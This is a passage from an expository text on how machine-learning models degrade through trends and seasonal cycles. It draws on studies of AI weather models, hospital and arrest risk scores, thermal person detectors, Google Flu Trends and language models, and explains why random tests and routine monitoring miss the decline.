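The errors were largest among the warmest tenth of nine-day forecasts, where FourCastNet was 0.91 K too cold and Pangu 0.34 K too cold. Among the coldest tenth, FourCastNet had almost no bias and Pangu was slightly too warm. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that the models had too few examples of modern heat. The training data held two to three times as many temperatures at or below the coldest tenth of recent winters as at or above the warmest tenth. The forecasts were for winter days, so they aren't direct evidence of how the models would handle a summer heatwave. Some of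 the bias may also have arisen because the forecasts started from an American weather agency's data but were compared with ERA5.

The researchers also tested ACE2, a model from the research institute Ai2 that simulates the climate for decades at a time. It was 0.35 K too cold over land in the winters of 1996 to 2010, and its temperatures again resembled those of 15 to 20 years before. ACE2's inputs include the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, which tracks the warming trend, but this did not fully solve the problem. Its errors were largest in the regions and season that had warmed most.

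ACE2's cold bias seems to come from a pull towards the average of its training data, which centred on about 1975. It can't be a simple failure to predict beyond the range of dates in that data, because the data covered 1940 to 1995, 2011 to 2019 and 2021 to 2022, and the test years lay within that range.

A year earlier, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) had reported a more encouraging result in *Robustness of AI-Based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*. They used Pangu, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European weather centre's AIFS to make ten-day forecasts starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. The simulated world was 2.9 K warmer than before industrialization and about 1.5 K warmer than 2023. The typical error in 2049 was similar to that in 2023, so the models kept useful skill in a climate warmer than any they had been trained on.

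Even so, two of the models drifted colder in 2049, AIFS by 0.04 K per day of forecast and Pangu by 0.07 K. Pangu also cooled by 0.03 K per day in 1955 and 2023, so nearly half of its 2049 drift seems to be a constant bias unrelated to the warmer climate. GraphCast showed no drift in the global average, but only because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans. In 1955, which was colder than the training years, AIFS and GraphCast warmed by 0.3 K over ten days.

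The test may make the models look somewhat better than they are. A physics-based program produced the 2049 weather, and AIFS and GraphCast had been fine-tuned on data from a closely related program. Rackow and colleagues suspect that this helped AIFS in the first two days of its forecasts.

The two studies are consistent because a short forecast starts from today's temperatures, which already contain the warming, and the model only has to predict how the weather will change from there. The physics behind that change is much the same in a warmer world. Most of the trend therefore reaches the model as covariate drift, and the relation it learned still roughly holds. The remaining bias is small compared with ordinary forecast errors, but it pulls forecasts towards the past climate.

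### Risk models in hospitals

Clinical models rarely have an input that tracks the trend so directly. Liberski and colleagues studied 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from September 2010 to January 2020, using a registry that kept the same definitions throughout. They tested 48 patient characteristics, such as age, cancer and cardiac arrest, and found that 22 had associations with death in intensive care that changed across five successive groups of patients.

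Of the 22 associations that changed, only the one between cancer and death followed a trend, moving in the same direction throughout. Patients with cancer had about the same odds of death as other patients in the first group (an odds ratio of 0.96) but less than half the odds in the last (0.46). Care for critically ill cancer patients has improved, but a regional cancer hospital also supplied a growing share of the data. The number of units contributing to the registry fell from 29 to 15. When the researchers adjusted for which unit treated each patient, only 11 of the 22 changes remained significant.

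They then combined 37 characteristics in one logistic regression. They trained it on the earliest group and tested it on the next, then added that group to the training data and repeated the process. Discrimination remained steady, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.80 in each test, and the calibration slopes stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. But the model overestimated the overall death rate in the last group, predicting that 44.4 percent would die when 40.5 percent did.

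The researchers conclude that the model suffered level drift, because changes in individual associations partly offset each other. They also argue that checking calibration and re-estimating the baseline risk are enough over ten years. Their test doesn't support quite so long a period, because they retrained the model before each new group, so no version was much more than three years old when it was applied to a patient.

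The size of the level drift is also uncertain. In the last group, 756 patients had an outcome code whose meaning the researchers couldn't confirm. Counting them as survivors is reasonable, because other fields recorded them as discharged in good condition. Leaving them out would have raised the group's death rate to 47.6 percent, and the data would have shown no fall in mortality. That rate is too high, since it leaves out only survivors, but the estimated drift still depends heavily on how two hospitals filled in a form.

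In *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data*, Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues (2022) used the English health records of about 1.1 million people to test whether models that predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years stay accurate over time. They trained each model on patients whose predictions started in 2000 or earlier, then tested it on patients from each year up to 2010, with those from 1999–2000 as the reference. Every model's AUROC fell as the gap from 1999–2000 grew, most clearly for heart failure and stroke. The AUROC of BEHRT, a neural network that reads a patient's medical history in order, fell more than those of the traditional statistical models, but BEHRT remained the most accurate.

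Pure level drift shifts every patient's risk without changing how patients rank, so it cannot explain the fall in discrimination. Most inputs, apart from blood pressure and smoking, had hardly changed, so Li and colleagues suspect concept drift. Calibration also worsened, especially for heart failure, the only one of the three diseases whose incidence changed substantially.

Retraining every year kept the AUROC within about 2 percent but barely improved calibration. One likely reason is that a five-year prediction takes five years to check. In this test, a model for patients in 2006 had learned from people whose predictions started no later than 2000, so it reflected how common heart failure was in the years after those predictions started. Some trends in this field are mild, however. A cardiovascular model in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) also over-predicted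 over time, in line with falling disease rates in British primary care, but the errors were not large.

*Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (Dong, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) also found small declines in performance, using data on 227,087 British heart operations. It trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 to predict death in hospital, then tested them on operations from January 2017 to March 2019. Fitted lines show the AUROC falling over the test period by about 0.01 for a random forest, 0.02 for XGBoost and logistic regression, and 0.04 for a neural network. The two tree-based models, random forest and XGBoost, performed best overall, so their inability to extrapolate did little harm when predicting a yes-or-no outcome over two years.

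Performance declined unevenly, dropping in late 2017 and again in the summer of 2018, when the mix of planned and emergency operations also shifted. Seasonal changes alone can't explain the decline, because all the models did worse in the first three months of 2019 than in the same months of 2017.

It is less clear whether the decline would harm patients. A peer reviewer questioned its clinical significance and objected to the study's main measure, which averages five scores for different things, such as discrimination and calibration. In *Authors' Response to Peer Reviews of "Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models"* (2024), the researchers replied that a single figure makes it easier to rank models and that the study also reports the five scores separately. To show what the decline might mean for patients, they extended the fitted lines to 2030 and judged the loss clinically significant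 for the neural network but not for XGBoost. Both judgments are weakly supported because they rely on projecting 27 months of data almost eleven years ahead.

### Predicting arrests in Chicago

Some American courts use statistical scores to help decide pretrial release, sentencing and parole. The people in the training data may have grown up in a different period from the people being scored.

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of this gap. The study used data on 1,057 people from a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods, with arrest records up to 2020. The researchers trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24 from characteristics such as sex, family poverty and self-control. They then applied the models to people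 born in the mid-1990s.

The models were well calibrated on the older group. A logistic regression with few inputs overestimated risk in the younger group by 89 percent, and another version with 35 inputs overestimated it by 56 percent. A person in the younger group whose predicted risk was 40 percent under the first model had a true risk of about 21 percent. The models over-predicted arrest in each of the three racial and ethnic groups the researchers examined. They still over-predicted, but by less, when the inputs included whether the person had been arrested at 17 or 18.

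Arrests had fallen steeply in the meantime, with drug arrests in Chicago down 90 percent between 1995 and 2020, according to an essay in Vital City by one of the researchers. In an earlier analysis of the same data, changes in behaviour and changes in policing each accounted for about half of the difference between the groups.

When Montana and colleagues trained the same model on the younger group, the intercept fell sharply, which is consistent with level drift from a general fall in arrests. Some coefficients also changed, so re-estimating the intercept would not fully repair the model. Having a parent or other caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger group. Having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of higher risk.

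The two kinds of drift are easy to confuse, as in the case of self-control. Sampson (2026), one of the study's researchers, reports that people born in the 1980s with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people born in the 1990s with low self-control, and concludes that the meaning of self-control had changed. Yet its coefficient was almost the same in both groups, 0.300 and 0.325. On these figures, self-control is an example of level drift, because low self-control raised the odds of arrest about as much as before, but from a much lower starting point.

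The old models also ranked individuals less accurately. The AUROC fell from 0.726 to 0.669 for the model with few inputs and from 0.730 to 0.712 for the one with many. On average, only 53 percent of the young people whom an old model placed in the riskiest quarter were also placed there by a model trained on the younger group. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance. The researchers point out that different methods agreed much better within the older group, but those models all learned from the same people, so that comparison doesn't capture chance differences between small samples.

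The study used research models and a sample of the general population. Courts assess people who have already been arrested, and their tools often rely on criminal history and predict over shorter periods. These differences could make the bias smaller or larger. But the gap in time is realistic. New York City used a tool developed in 2003 to predict whether defendants would return to court, and didn't update it until 2020.

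### When a trend does little harm

Pure level drift does not affect decisions that depend only on ranking. If a city offers 50 mentoring places to the young people with the highest predicted risk, the same 50 get them whether the true odds match the predictions or are all half as high. The drift would matter more to whoever decides whether to fund the programme, because there would be fewer arrests to prevent. The Perry Preschool Program in the United States had estimated benefits of more than seven times its costs, but its children were born around 1960 and grew up as crime was rising. Montana and colleagues doubt that the same ratio can be assumed for children born when crime was falling.

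Other decisions depend on the level of risk. Doctors considering whether to withdraw life support need to know a patient's chance of survival, and knowing that other patients are more likely to live doesn't help. Neil, Sampson and Nagin make a similar argument about courts in *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021). They argue that errors in the level of risk matter more for policy than errors in ranking, because the cost of crime to society depends on the level.

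Changes can also cancel each other out, as they partly did in the Silesian model, but this helps only if the decision depends on the combined result. GraphCast's forecasts for the simulated 2049 had the right global average temperature because they were too cold over land and too warm over the tropical oceans. A farmer using them would still get forecasts that were too cold.

A trend also does less harm when the model's inputs reflect it, as today's temperature does in a ten-day forecast. Such inputs are harder to find for social trends. Montana and colleagues tried adding neighbourhood poverty, home ownership and other census figures from several points in each person's childhood, but the over-prediction remained. A model that projected continued declines in arrests might have done better on the group born in the mid-1990s, but many of those declines have since levelled off or reversed.

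## How seasonal cycles produce errors that come and go

A trend makes new data differ more from the training data every year, but with a seasonal cycle the data become similar to the training data again. A model's error under a seasonal cycle therefore depends more on the time of year than on the model's age.

### Error and the time of year

In one version of the town described earlier, electricity use climbs from 100 units a day in January to 140 in July and then falls back. If it follows a smooth wave, use $t$ months after January is

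$$y_t = 120 - 20\cos(2\pi t/12).$$

A model fitted to a single month $t_0$ keeps forecasting that month's value, so its error (forecast minus outcome) is

$$20\left[\cos(2\pi t/12) - \cos(2\pi t_0/12)\right].$$

| Month | Error of a model fitted to January | Error of a model fitted to April |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0 | 20 |
| February | −2.7 | 17.3 |
| April | −20 | 0 |
| July | −40 | −20 |
| October | −20 | 0 |

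The January model is worst in July, at the opposite point of the cycle, and accurate again the next January. The April model is accurate again in October, because demand passes through 120 units both as it rises and as it falls. The error depends on how much conditions differ from those in training, which the number of months in between only roughly indicates. With real seasons, a model may not have a second accurate month, since April and October can be equally warm but differ in daylight or school holidays.

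The April model's errors cancel over a full year, even though it is 20 units off in both January and July. The January model's forecasts are never too high, and on average they are 20 units too low. In February the forecast is only 2.7 units too low, but between March and May the shortfall grows by 10 units a month.

### What changes with the season

Seasonal changes in daylight, leaves, snow and clothing alter what a camera records, which is a form of covariate drift. A person detector trained only on winter images may fail in summer because those images include no people in light clothes on warm pavement.

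Seasons also change how common an outcome is. Suppose fever with cough is three times as common among a clinic's influenza patients as among its other patients. By Bayes' rule, observing these symptoms triples the odds that a patient has influenza. If 30 percent of patients have influenza in January, the odds rise from 3/7 to 9/7, a probability of 56 percent. If 2 percent have it in July, the probability given the same symptoms is only 5.8 percent.

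Suppose the clinic prescribes an antiviral drug when the predicted probability of influenza is above 20 percent. A model fitted in January would recommend the drug for every July patient with fever and cough, although about 94 percent of them don't have influenza. A model fitted in July would recommend it for none of the January patients with those symptoms, although more than half of them have influenza. Each model becomes accurate again when the season it was fitted in returns.

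In other cases, the season changes which outcome an input indicates, even though each outcome stays as common as before. Many succulent plants change colour during the year, so red leaves might indicate one species in winter and another in summer.

### A thermal camera in a Danish harbour

In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues used a fixed thermal camera, which forms pictures from heat instead of light, to study the effect of changing images. They pointed it at the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and collected two-minute clips every half hour from January to August. Weather and season change the contrast between people and their surroundings, and can reverse which looks brighter.

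The researchers trained two programs that find people in images, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, on 100 images from February, the coldest month, and tested them on 100 images each from January, April and August. The score was mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program finds more of the people with fewer false detections. YOLOv5 scored 0.79 in January, 0.49 in April and 0.48 in August. Faster R-CNN scored 0.64, 0.26 and 0.32 in the same months.

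The models performed about as badly in April as in August, although the temperature averaged 4.5 °C in April and 16.9 °C in August. April was the wettest and most humid month in the weather records, and temperature and humidity were the conditions most closely related to the models' errors. With only 100 images per month, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

Nikolov and colleagues also tested programs that compress an image and then rebuild it. The simplest had an average error of 0.0042 in January and 0.0147 in August. But a program that predicted each video frame from the four before it had almost the same error in all three months (0.0007, 0.0006 and 0.0007). The researchers think its design let it reproduce the background almost exactly. The four earlier frames come from the same season as the frame it predicts, so it doesn't need to have learned what August looks like. This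 test measured only how accurately the program reproduced images, not whether it would detect a burglary or a fall.

*ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest with 184 registered participants that used an extended version of the same recordings. The programs had to find bicycles, motorcycles and other vehicles as well as people. The table shows scores for the organizers' baseline (a standard YOLOv5) and the winning team's program, both trained on all of February. The contest required more precise locations than the earlier study, so its scores are lower.

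| Test month | Baseline | Winning team |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| March | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| April | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| May | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| June | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| July | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| August | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| September | 0.18 | 0.48 |

Both programs' scores fell until July and then partly or fully recovered. Temperature alone can't explain the low point, because July averaged 12.9 °C in the weather records, cooler than June (16.4 °C) and August (16.9 °C). The winning team's September score was higher than its January score, which suggests that some months' scenes were easier. The table also combines parts of two years, because the camera recorded the summer months in 2020 and January to April in 2021.

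Adding training images from the same part of the cycle had uneven effects. When the winning team trained on all of February instead of one week, its January score rose from 0.37 to 0.41, but its July score rose only from 0.251 to 0.257. The baseline gained more in July (0.04) than in January (0.01), but its July score was still less than half its January score.

### Training on one season or on all of them

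The Danish detectors were always trained on winter images. *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared training on one season with training on the whole year. Its dataset contains 11,195 photographs of 258 kinds of succulent plant, taken in 38 Chinese cities over 47 consecutive months. Many of the plants change colour with the seasons, and some kinds look very alike.

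Every model was less accurate after training on a single season, by 1.8 to 7.9 percentage points, and the best accuracy fell from 78.9 to 71.1 percent. Both groups of models were tested on the same photographs from all seasons. The two training sets were also the same size, so a lack of images cannot explain the drop.

Models built on a vision transformer, a newer type of neural network, lost 6.0 to 7.9 points, while those built on ResNet-50, an older type, lost 1.8 to 5.3. The best transformer model led the best ResNet model by 3.7 points with training images from the whole year, but by only 1.0 with images from one season. Two of the transformer models used methods designed to learn features that stay reliable across different settings, and each lost about 7.8 points. Such methods have little to compare when the training set covers only one season.

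These losses probably understate the error at the worst time of year, because the test set included photographs from the training season and some of the plants hardly change with the seasons.

### Counting cotton pests in India

Seasonal errors are harder to isolate once a system is in use. Researchers at the Wadhwani Institute for Artificial Intelligence built a phone app for cotton farmers in India. A farmer empties an insect trap onto white paper and photographs the catch, and the app counts the pests and recommends what to do. India has two main cotton seasons a year, one from about March to June and a larger one from about July to December.

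White, Madaan and colleagues (*A Case for Rejection in Low Resource ML Deployment*, 2022) tested the counting model on images from the seasons between 2018 and 2020. For each new season, they compared a model trained only on earlier seasons with one also trained on images from the new season. The error of the models trained only on earlier seasons rose from season to season, and adding images from the new season always reduced it.

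A trend in how people used the app probably contributed at least as much to this apparently seasonal error as the time of year did. By the second half of 2020, the training data included the same months of 2018 and 2019, so a purely seasonal error should have come down again. Instead, the error rose. The number of users had grown in the meantime, and some had started to submit photographs of bicycles, whole fields, or pests on plastic sheets and dirty paper.

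The researchers also examined letting the model reject some images and give no advice on them. Rejecting the 10 percent of images with the largest counting errors would have cut the error in late 2020 by almost 66 percent, but no real system could identify exactly those images. A practical version rejected images when the model's typical confidence in the insects it had found was low. This also reduced the error, but it left some farmers without an answer.

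### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008, estimated influenza activity from internet searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, already published the share of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, but its figures arrived one to two weeks late. Google's estimates came out after about a day.

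Google's engineers started with weekly counts of 50 million common search queries. A program compared each query's history with the CDC's figures and ranked the queries by how closely they matched. The engineers then combined the top queries and found that using 45 gave the best estimates for data left out of the fitting. With $Q$ for these queries' share of all searches and $I$ for the share of visits due to influenza-like illness, the model was

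$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}.$$

A search through 50 million queries will find some that match influenza rates by coincidence. The paper that introduced the system, *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, reports that "high school basketball" was among the top 100 queries, because the basketball season tends to coincide with influenza. Accuracy dropped steeply when the engineers added the 81st query, "oscar nominations". The final model included neither query, and all 45 that it used had some connection with illness.

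Even so, many of the queries had only a loose connection with influenza. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, grouped them by subject. Searches about complications such as pneumonia made up 42 percent of the volume, related diseases such as strep throat 16 percent, antibiotics 12 percent, and influenza symptoms only 8 percent. The data used to build and test the model contained only ordinary seasonal outbreaks, so searches that followed influenza rose and fell with those that followed winter illness in general. This is the collinearity problem again, and data from more ordinary winters would not have solved it.

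In spring 2009, a new strain of influenza, H1N1, spread across the United States outside the usual flu season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with the official figures for this and later outbreaks. The last column of the table shows Google's total for visits above the level expected for the time of year, divided by the official total. A value of 1 means the two totals are equal.

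| Outbreak | Official peak (share of visits) | Google's peak | Google's excess divided by official excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009, revised model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13, revised model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

Google's original model missed almost the entire spring wave of influenza-like illness. In New York City, the illness reached 14.3 percent of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4 percent.

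Google released a revised model in September 2009, after adding the first months of the pandemic to the training data. The revised model used about 160 queries, up from about 40. Queries about influenza symptoms now made up 69 percent of the search volume, and no queries about antibiotics remained. Data from a single outbreak outside winter had allowed the program to distinguish searches that followed influenza from those that followed the season. For the spring wave, the revised model's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the original model's. This comparison is biased toward the revised model because its training data included those weeks, but the model also performed well nationally that autumn, on data not used in training.

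Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, concluded that both models had performed well before and during the pandemic, though the revised one did better. They based this judgment of the original partly on its correlation of 0.91 with the official figures over the whole pandemic. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation is a poor measure because it shows whether two series rise and fall together, not whether they are similar in size. During the spring wave in the mid-Atlantic states, Google's estimate rose by only about 0.11 points for each point the official figure rose.

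The 2009 failure probably had causes besides the season. Cook and colleagues suggest that people may use different search terms when they have influenza in summer, but they also point to changes in how readily people went to the doctor and to fewer searches about complications. Searches for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking the official figures throughout the pandemic, but searches for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell short of them, most obviously in the second wave, which peaked in October. A gap caused only by warm weather should have narrowed as winter approached. The new virus, or the public's response to it, also seems to have changed how searches related to the official figures.

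Data from southern China give clearer evidence that some illness searches rise with winter rather than with influenza. In Guangdong province, influenza-like illness usually peaked in July or August, but *Using Google Trends for Influenza Surveillance in South China* found more searches for "common cold" and "cough" from December to February. A model that relied on those terms would have predicted an influenza peak in winter instead of summer.

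The overestimate of 2012–13 needs a different explanation, because that outbreak came in winter, a season the training data covered well. Olson and colleagues suspect that media coverage changed what people searched for and how readily they sought care. This is plausible because 72 percent of the revised model's queries contained the word "flu", compared with 14 percent of the original's, and healthy people may search for such terms when influenza is in the news. But Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not test the idea.

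The official figures were also an imperfect standard, because influenza-like illness does not always match actual infections with the virus, as Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues (2011) point out in *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that Google recalibrated its model again for the 2013–14 season. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

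### Yearly patterns in language models

The language people use also changes with the time of year. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) measured this in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*. They took the smallest model in Google's T5 family of language models and trained a separate copy further on English news articles from each month between 2012 and 2016. Two months lacked data, which left 58 models. They tested each model on each of the 58 months, for a total of 3,364 tests.

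The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the words of a text better. Each model did best on text from its own month and relatively well on text from the same month in other years, so the pattern repeated every twelve months. News from one December probably covers many of the same holidays, sports and annual events as news from the next, but the researchers did not test which subjects were responsible.

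The same pattern appeared in the models' parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the original parameters from the new ones to isolate what a month of news had changed. These changes were more alike for the same month in different years. Models with more similar changes also tended to do better on each other's text (the correlation between similarity and performance loss was −0.67).

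When Nylund and colleagues trained models on whole years instead of months, the seasonal pattern disappeared and a roughly steady decline remained. The decline was small for predicting ordinary news. A larger T5 model trained on 2012 had an average perplexity of 13.92 for the years between 2012 and 2016, compared with 13.65 for models trained on the test year. The decline was much greater for classifying political affiliation. On a score from 0 to 1, a model trained on 2015 averaged 0.69 on the years 2016 to 2019, while models trained on the test year averaged 0.83.

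These results apply most directly to models that developers adapt with text from a short period. A large model's training data usually covers every season many times, so its errors are less likely to come from a missing season than from outdated knowledge.

### Tracking ships through a whole year

Some models trained on one month of data work almost equally well all year. *Detecting Intentional AIS Shutdown in Open Sea Maritime Surveillance* (Bernabé, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses satellite recordings of the radio messages in which ships report their identity and position. Some captains switch off the transmitter to hide illegal fishing. The model predicts whether another message from a ship will arrive within ten minutes, and the system raises an alert when a predicted message doesn't arrive.

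The researchers trained one model on data from January 2020 and tested it on every other month of that year. They compared it with models retrained each month on the previous month's data. The January model was right 99.67 percent of the time on average, and the retrained models 99.75 percent. The study reports a largest monthly difference of 0.15 percentage points, but its October figures differ by 0.20 points (99.64 against 99.84 percent). In November the January model was slightly better than the retrained one.

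The likely reason is how the researchers prepared the inputs. For a ship's past messages, they removed the date and absolute position and kept the time and distance between consecutive messages, the ship's speed and the time of day. A gap of 50 seconds between messages looks the same in January and July. The model did receive the ship's latest absolute position, and shipping routes can change with the seasons, which may explain the small remaining differences. The data also came from all over the world, so the January training set included the southern summer. Bernabé and colleagues did not test a version that included the date, so they have not shown how much the relative inputs contributed.

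The result is somewhat less reassuring when measured in mistakes. In October, the January model was wrong in 0.36 percent of cases and the retrained model in 0.16 percent, less than half as many. Across the 4.5 million ship tracks in the main test, the average difference of 0.08 percentage points would mean about 3,600 more mistakes from the January model. The method flagged 8,868 of those tracks as suspicious, so the extra mistakes could matter to the people who investigate them.

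The test also could not show the harm a season can do by changing how common the outcome is, because the researchers built every monthly dataset so that another message arrived in exactly half the cases. In real use that share could vary, since the number of messages the satellites collected ranged from 80 million in December to 513 million in May, partly because of technical faults. The study does show that the relation between inputs and outcome was stable.

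### What decides whether a season matters

A model trained in season $s_0$ learns $P(y \mid x, s_0)$, the probability of an outcome given the inputs at that time of year. It remains accurate in season $s$ if its training data contained inputs like those it meets in $s$, and if

$$P(y \mid x, s) = P(y \mid x, s_0)$$

for those inputs. The ship-tracking model came close to meeting both conditions. The Danish detectors mainly failed for lack of summer images, while the original Google model failed because the same amount of searching meant a different amount of influenza.

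A rough test is to ask whether an expert who didn't know the date could answer correctly from the inputs alone. An expert could find the people in a thermal image taken in August without knowing the month, so a detector can learn to do so from more varied images. A doctor told only that a patient has a fever and a cough could not judge the chance of influenza without knowing how common it was at the time. A model for that task needs the date or, better, a recent measure of how common influenza is. Yang, Santillana and Kou took this approach in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, where their model combines Google searches with earlier influenza figures.

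Even when a season makes predictions wrong, it changes decisions only in the cases that the error moves across the decision threshold.

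## Why testing and routine monitoring miss the decline

Hospitals, lenders and security companies could correct many of the errors described so far if they knew about them. Often they don't, because of silent degradation, in which drift makes a model less accurate without causing a software fault, triggering an alarm or showing up in the usual tests and metrics.

### Why the software gives no warning

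Ordinary monitoring software detects failures such as a program crashing or a sensor sending text instead of a number. Drift can occur without any such failure. The program receives a new case with every field filled in, applies the same function as before, and returns a plausible number in the usual time.

The output $f(x)$ depends only on the inputs and the fixed parameters. If concept drift changes $P_t(y \mid x)$ but not the distribution of inputs, the distribution of outputs stays the same too. Monitoring inputs and outputs therefore can't detect the fault without data on the true outcomes.

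Many models also output a confidence, usually the predicted probability of the answer they give. The model computes it from the same fixed parameters, so pure concept drift doesn't change it either. When the inputs change, confidence may rise. Suppose a logistic regression with a single input $x$ has log-odds of $x - 5$, and the training data contained values of $x$ from 0 to 10. At $x = 8$, its confidence is 95 percent. If a trend raises $x$ to 15, beyond any training example, its confidence is 99.995 percent.

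*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image-processing networks, each with a simple classifier added, on satellite images degraded with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, yet the models remained overconfident. The accuracy gained by discarding the 10 percent of answers with the lowest confidence shrank to about zero as the images got worse, because many of the wrong answers had high confidence. A standard method of rescaling confidence, fitted on clear images, made almost no difference under moderate cloud.

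Simulated damage this heavy is more extreme than most seasonal changes, so the figures don't apply to an ordinary winter. But they show that a model's confidence isn't a reliable warning of decline.

People using a model may not notice its errors either. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable and they are busy or near the end of a shift. A model with a seasonal fault may be reliable for most of the year, so its users have good reason to stop checking before the months when it fails.

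### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Comparing predictions with true outcomes would reveal the errors, but the outcomes can take a long time to arrive. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), the wait is several days for most card payments, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. If outcomes take two years to arrive, the newest error rate is for decisions made two years ago. If a trend is making the errors grow, that rate leaves out the last two years of growth.

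*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) used a simulation to test how delays in receiving outcome data affect the monitoring of a model that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. An alarm would go off if precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell more than 5 percent below its starting level. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. When they were delayed by months to years, which is realistic in mental health, the alarm did not go off before the simulation ended.

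Some outcomes are never observed. A lender learns whether a borrower defaults only if it grants the loan, a problem that *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10 percent. If defaults become more common, more of its loans will go bad than predicted, which will eventually reveal the error. If defaults become rarer, the lender will refuse people whose true risk is only 8 percent, and its records will never show that most of them would have repaid.

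A model's advice can also change the outcome, as *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out for clinics. If a model correctly warns of an infection and a doctor prevents it with antibiotics, the record looks like a false alarm. The same review describes a system that uses diagnoses from radiologists' written reports in place of confirmed outcomes. This is faster, but the diagnoses can be wrong.

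Other software estimates accuracy without outcomes, using the model's own confidence. If a model gives 100 answers, each with 90 percent confidence, the estimate is 90 correct answers. This works only while the model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* calls the approach circular because it becomes less reliable when monitoring matters most.

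Many organisations don't look for a decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of American hospitals in which only 58.1 percent monitored their models after introducing them in 2024. Most of those did not check continuously for drift.

### Random and time-ordered tests

Testing before release could reveal some of these faults, but developers often set aside a random share of their examples for the test. The training and test sets then both include examples from every period in the data, so the test doesn't measure how well the model predicts a period it hasn't seen.

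Suppose a developer has 36 months of data from the town where daily electricity use starts at 100 units and grows by one unit a month. The developer fits a regression tree detailed enough to put each month in its own group. If the test set is a random fifth of the days, the training set contains other days from the same months, and the error is close to zero. If the developer instead trains on months 0 to 23 and tests on the last twelve, the tree predicts 123 units for every month while use climbs from 124 to 135, so the average error is 6.5 units. A tree trained on all 36 months would do just as badly in the fourth year, even though the random test showed almost no error.

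The random test estimates how well a model predicts other cases from the period its training data covers, while the time-ordered test estimates how well it predicts cases from the period that follows. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) argues that only the second estimate matters when the model is in use.

If a developer runs a time-ordered test by training a model on data from January to September and testing it on data from October to December, a poor score could come from a trend or from a season missing from the training data. If all the data come from March to June, no test on those data can show how the model will perform in December.

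### Medical predictions over several decades

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, compared the two kinds of test on eight medical datasets. They first tested models on random splits of the data from the whole period. Then they simulated a hospital releasing a model at each point in the past by training it only on data up to that point and testing it on every later period. They measured discrimination with the AUROC.

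Scores from the random test were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have released by that date. Few researchers had been checking for this. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account in their tests.

The ranking of the models also changed. In the random test for lung cancer survival, a neural network scored 0.898 and logistic regression 0.894. In tests on later patients, logistic regression overtook it once the models were four years old. This took five years for colon cancer and 30 for breast cancer, which is too long to matter for most hospitals. Boosted trees stayed ahead throughout for breast cancer and for patients awaiting liver transplants, so the results don't support always choosing the simplest model.

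The researchers also compared training on only the latest four periods (months for the COVID-19 data, years for the rest) with training on all earlier data.

| Data | Number of examples | Recent window compared with full history |
|---|---|---|
| Breast and lung cancer | 462,023 and 457,695 | Similar at first, much worse when 8 to 22 years old |
| Colon cancer | 254,112 | Little difference |
| COVID-19, United States | 941,140 | Better at every age |
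| COVID-19, south-western Pennsylvania | 35,293 | Worse |
| Intensive care, liver transplants and chest X-rays | 53,050, 143,709 and 376,204 | Similar or slightly better when new, worse later |

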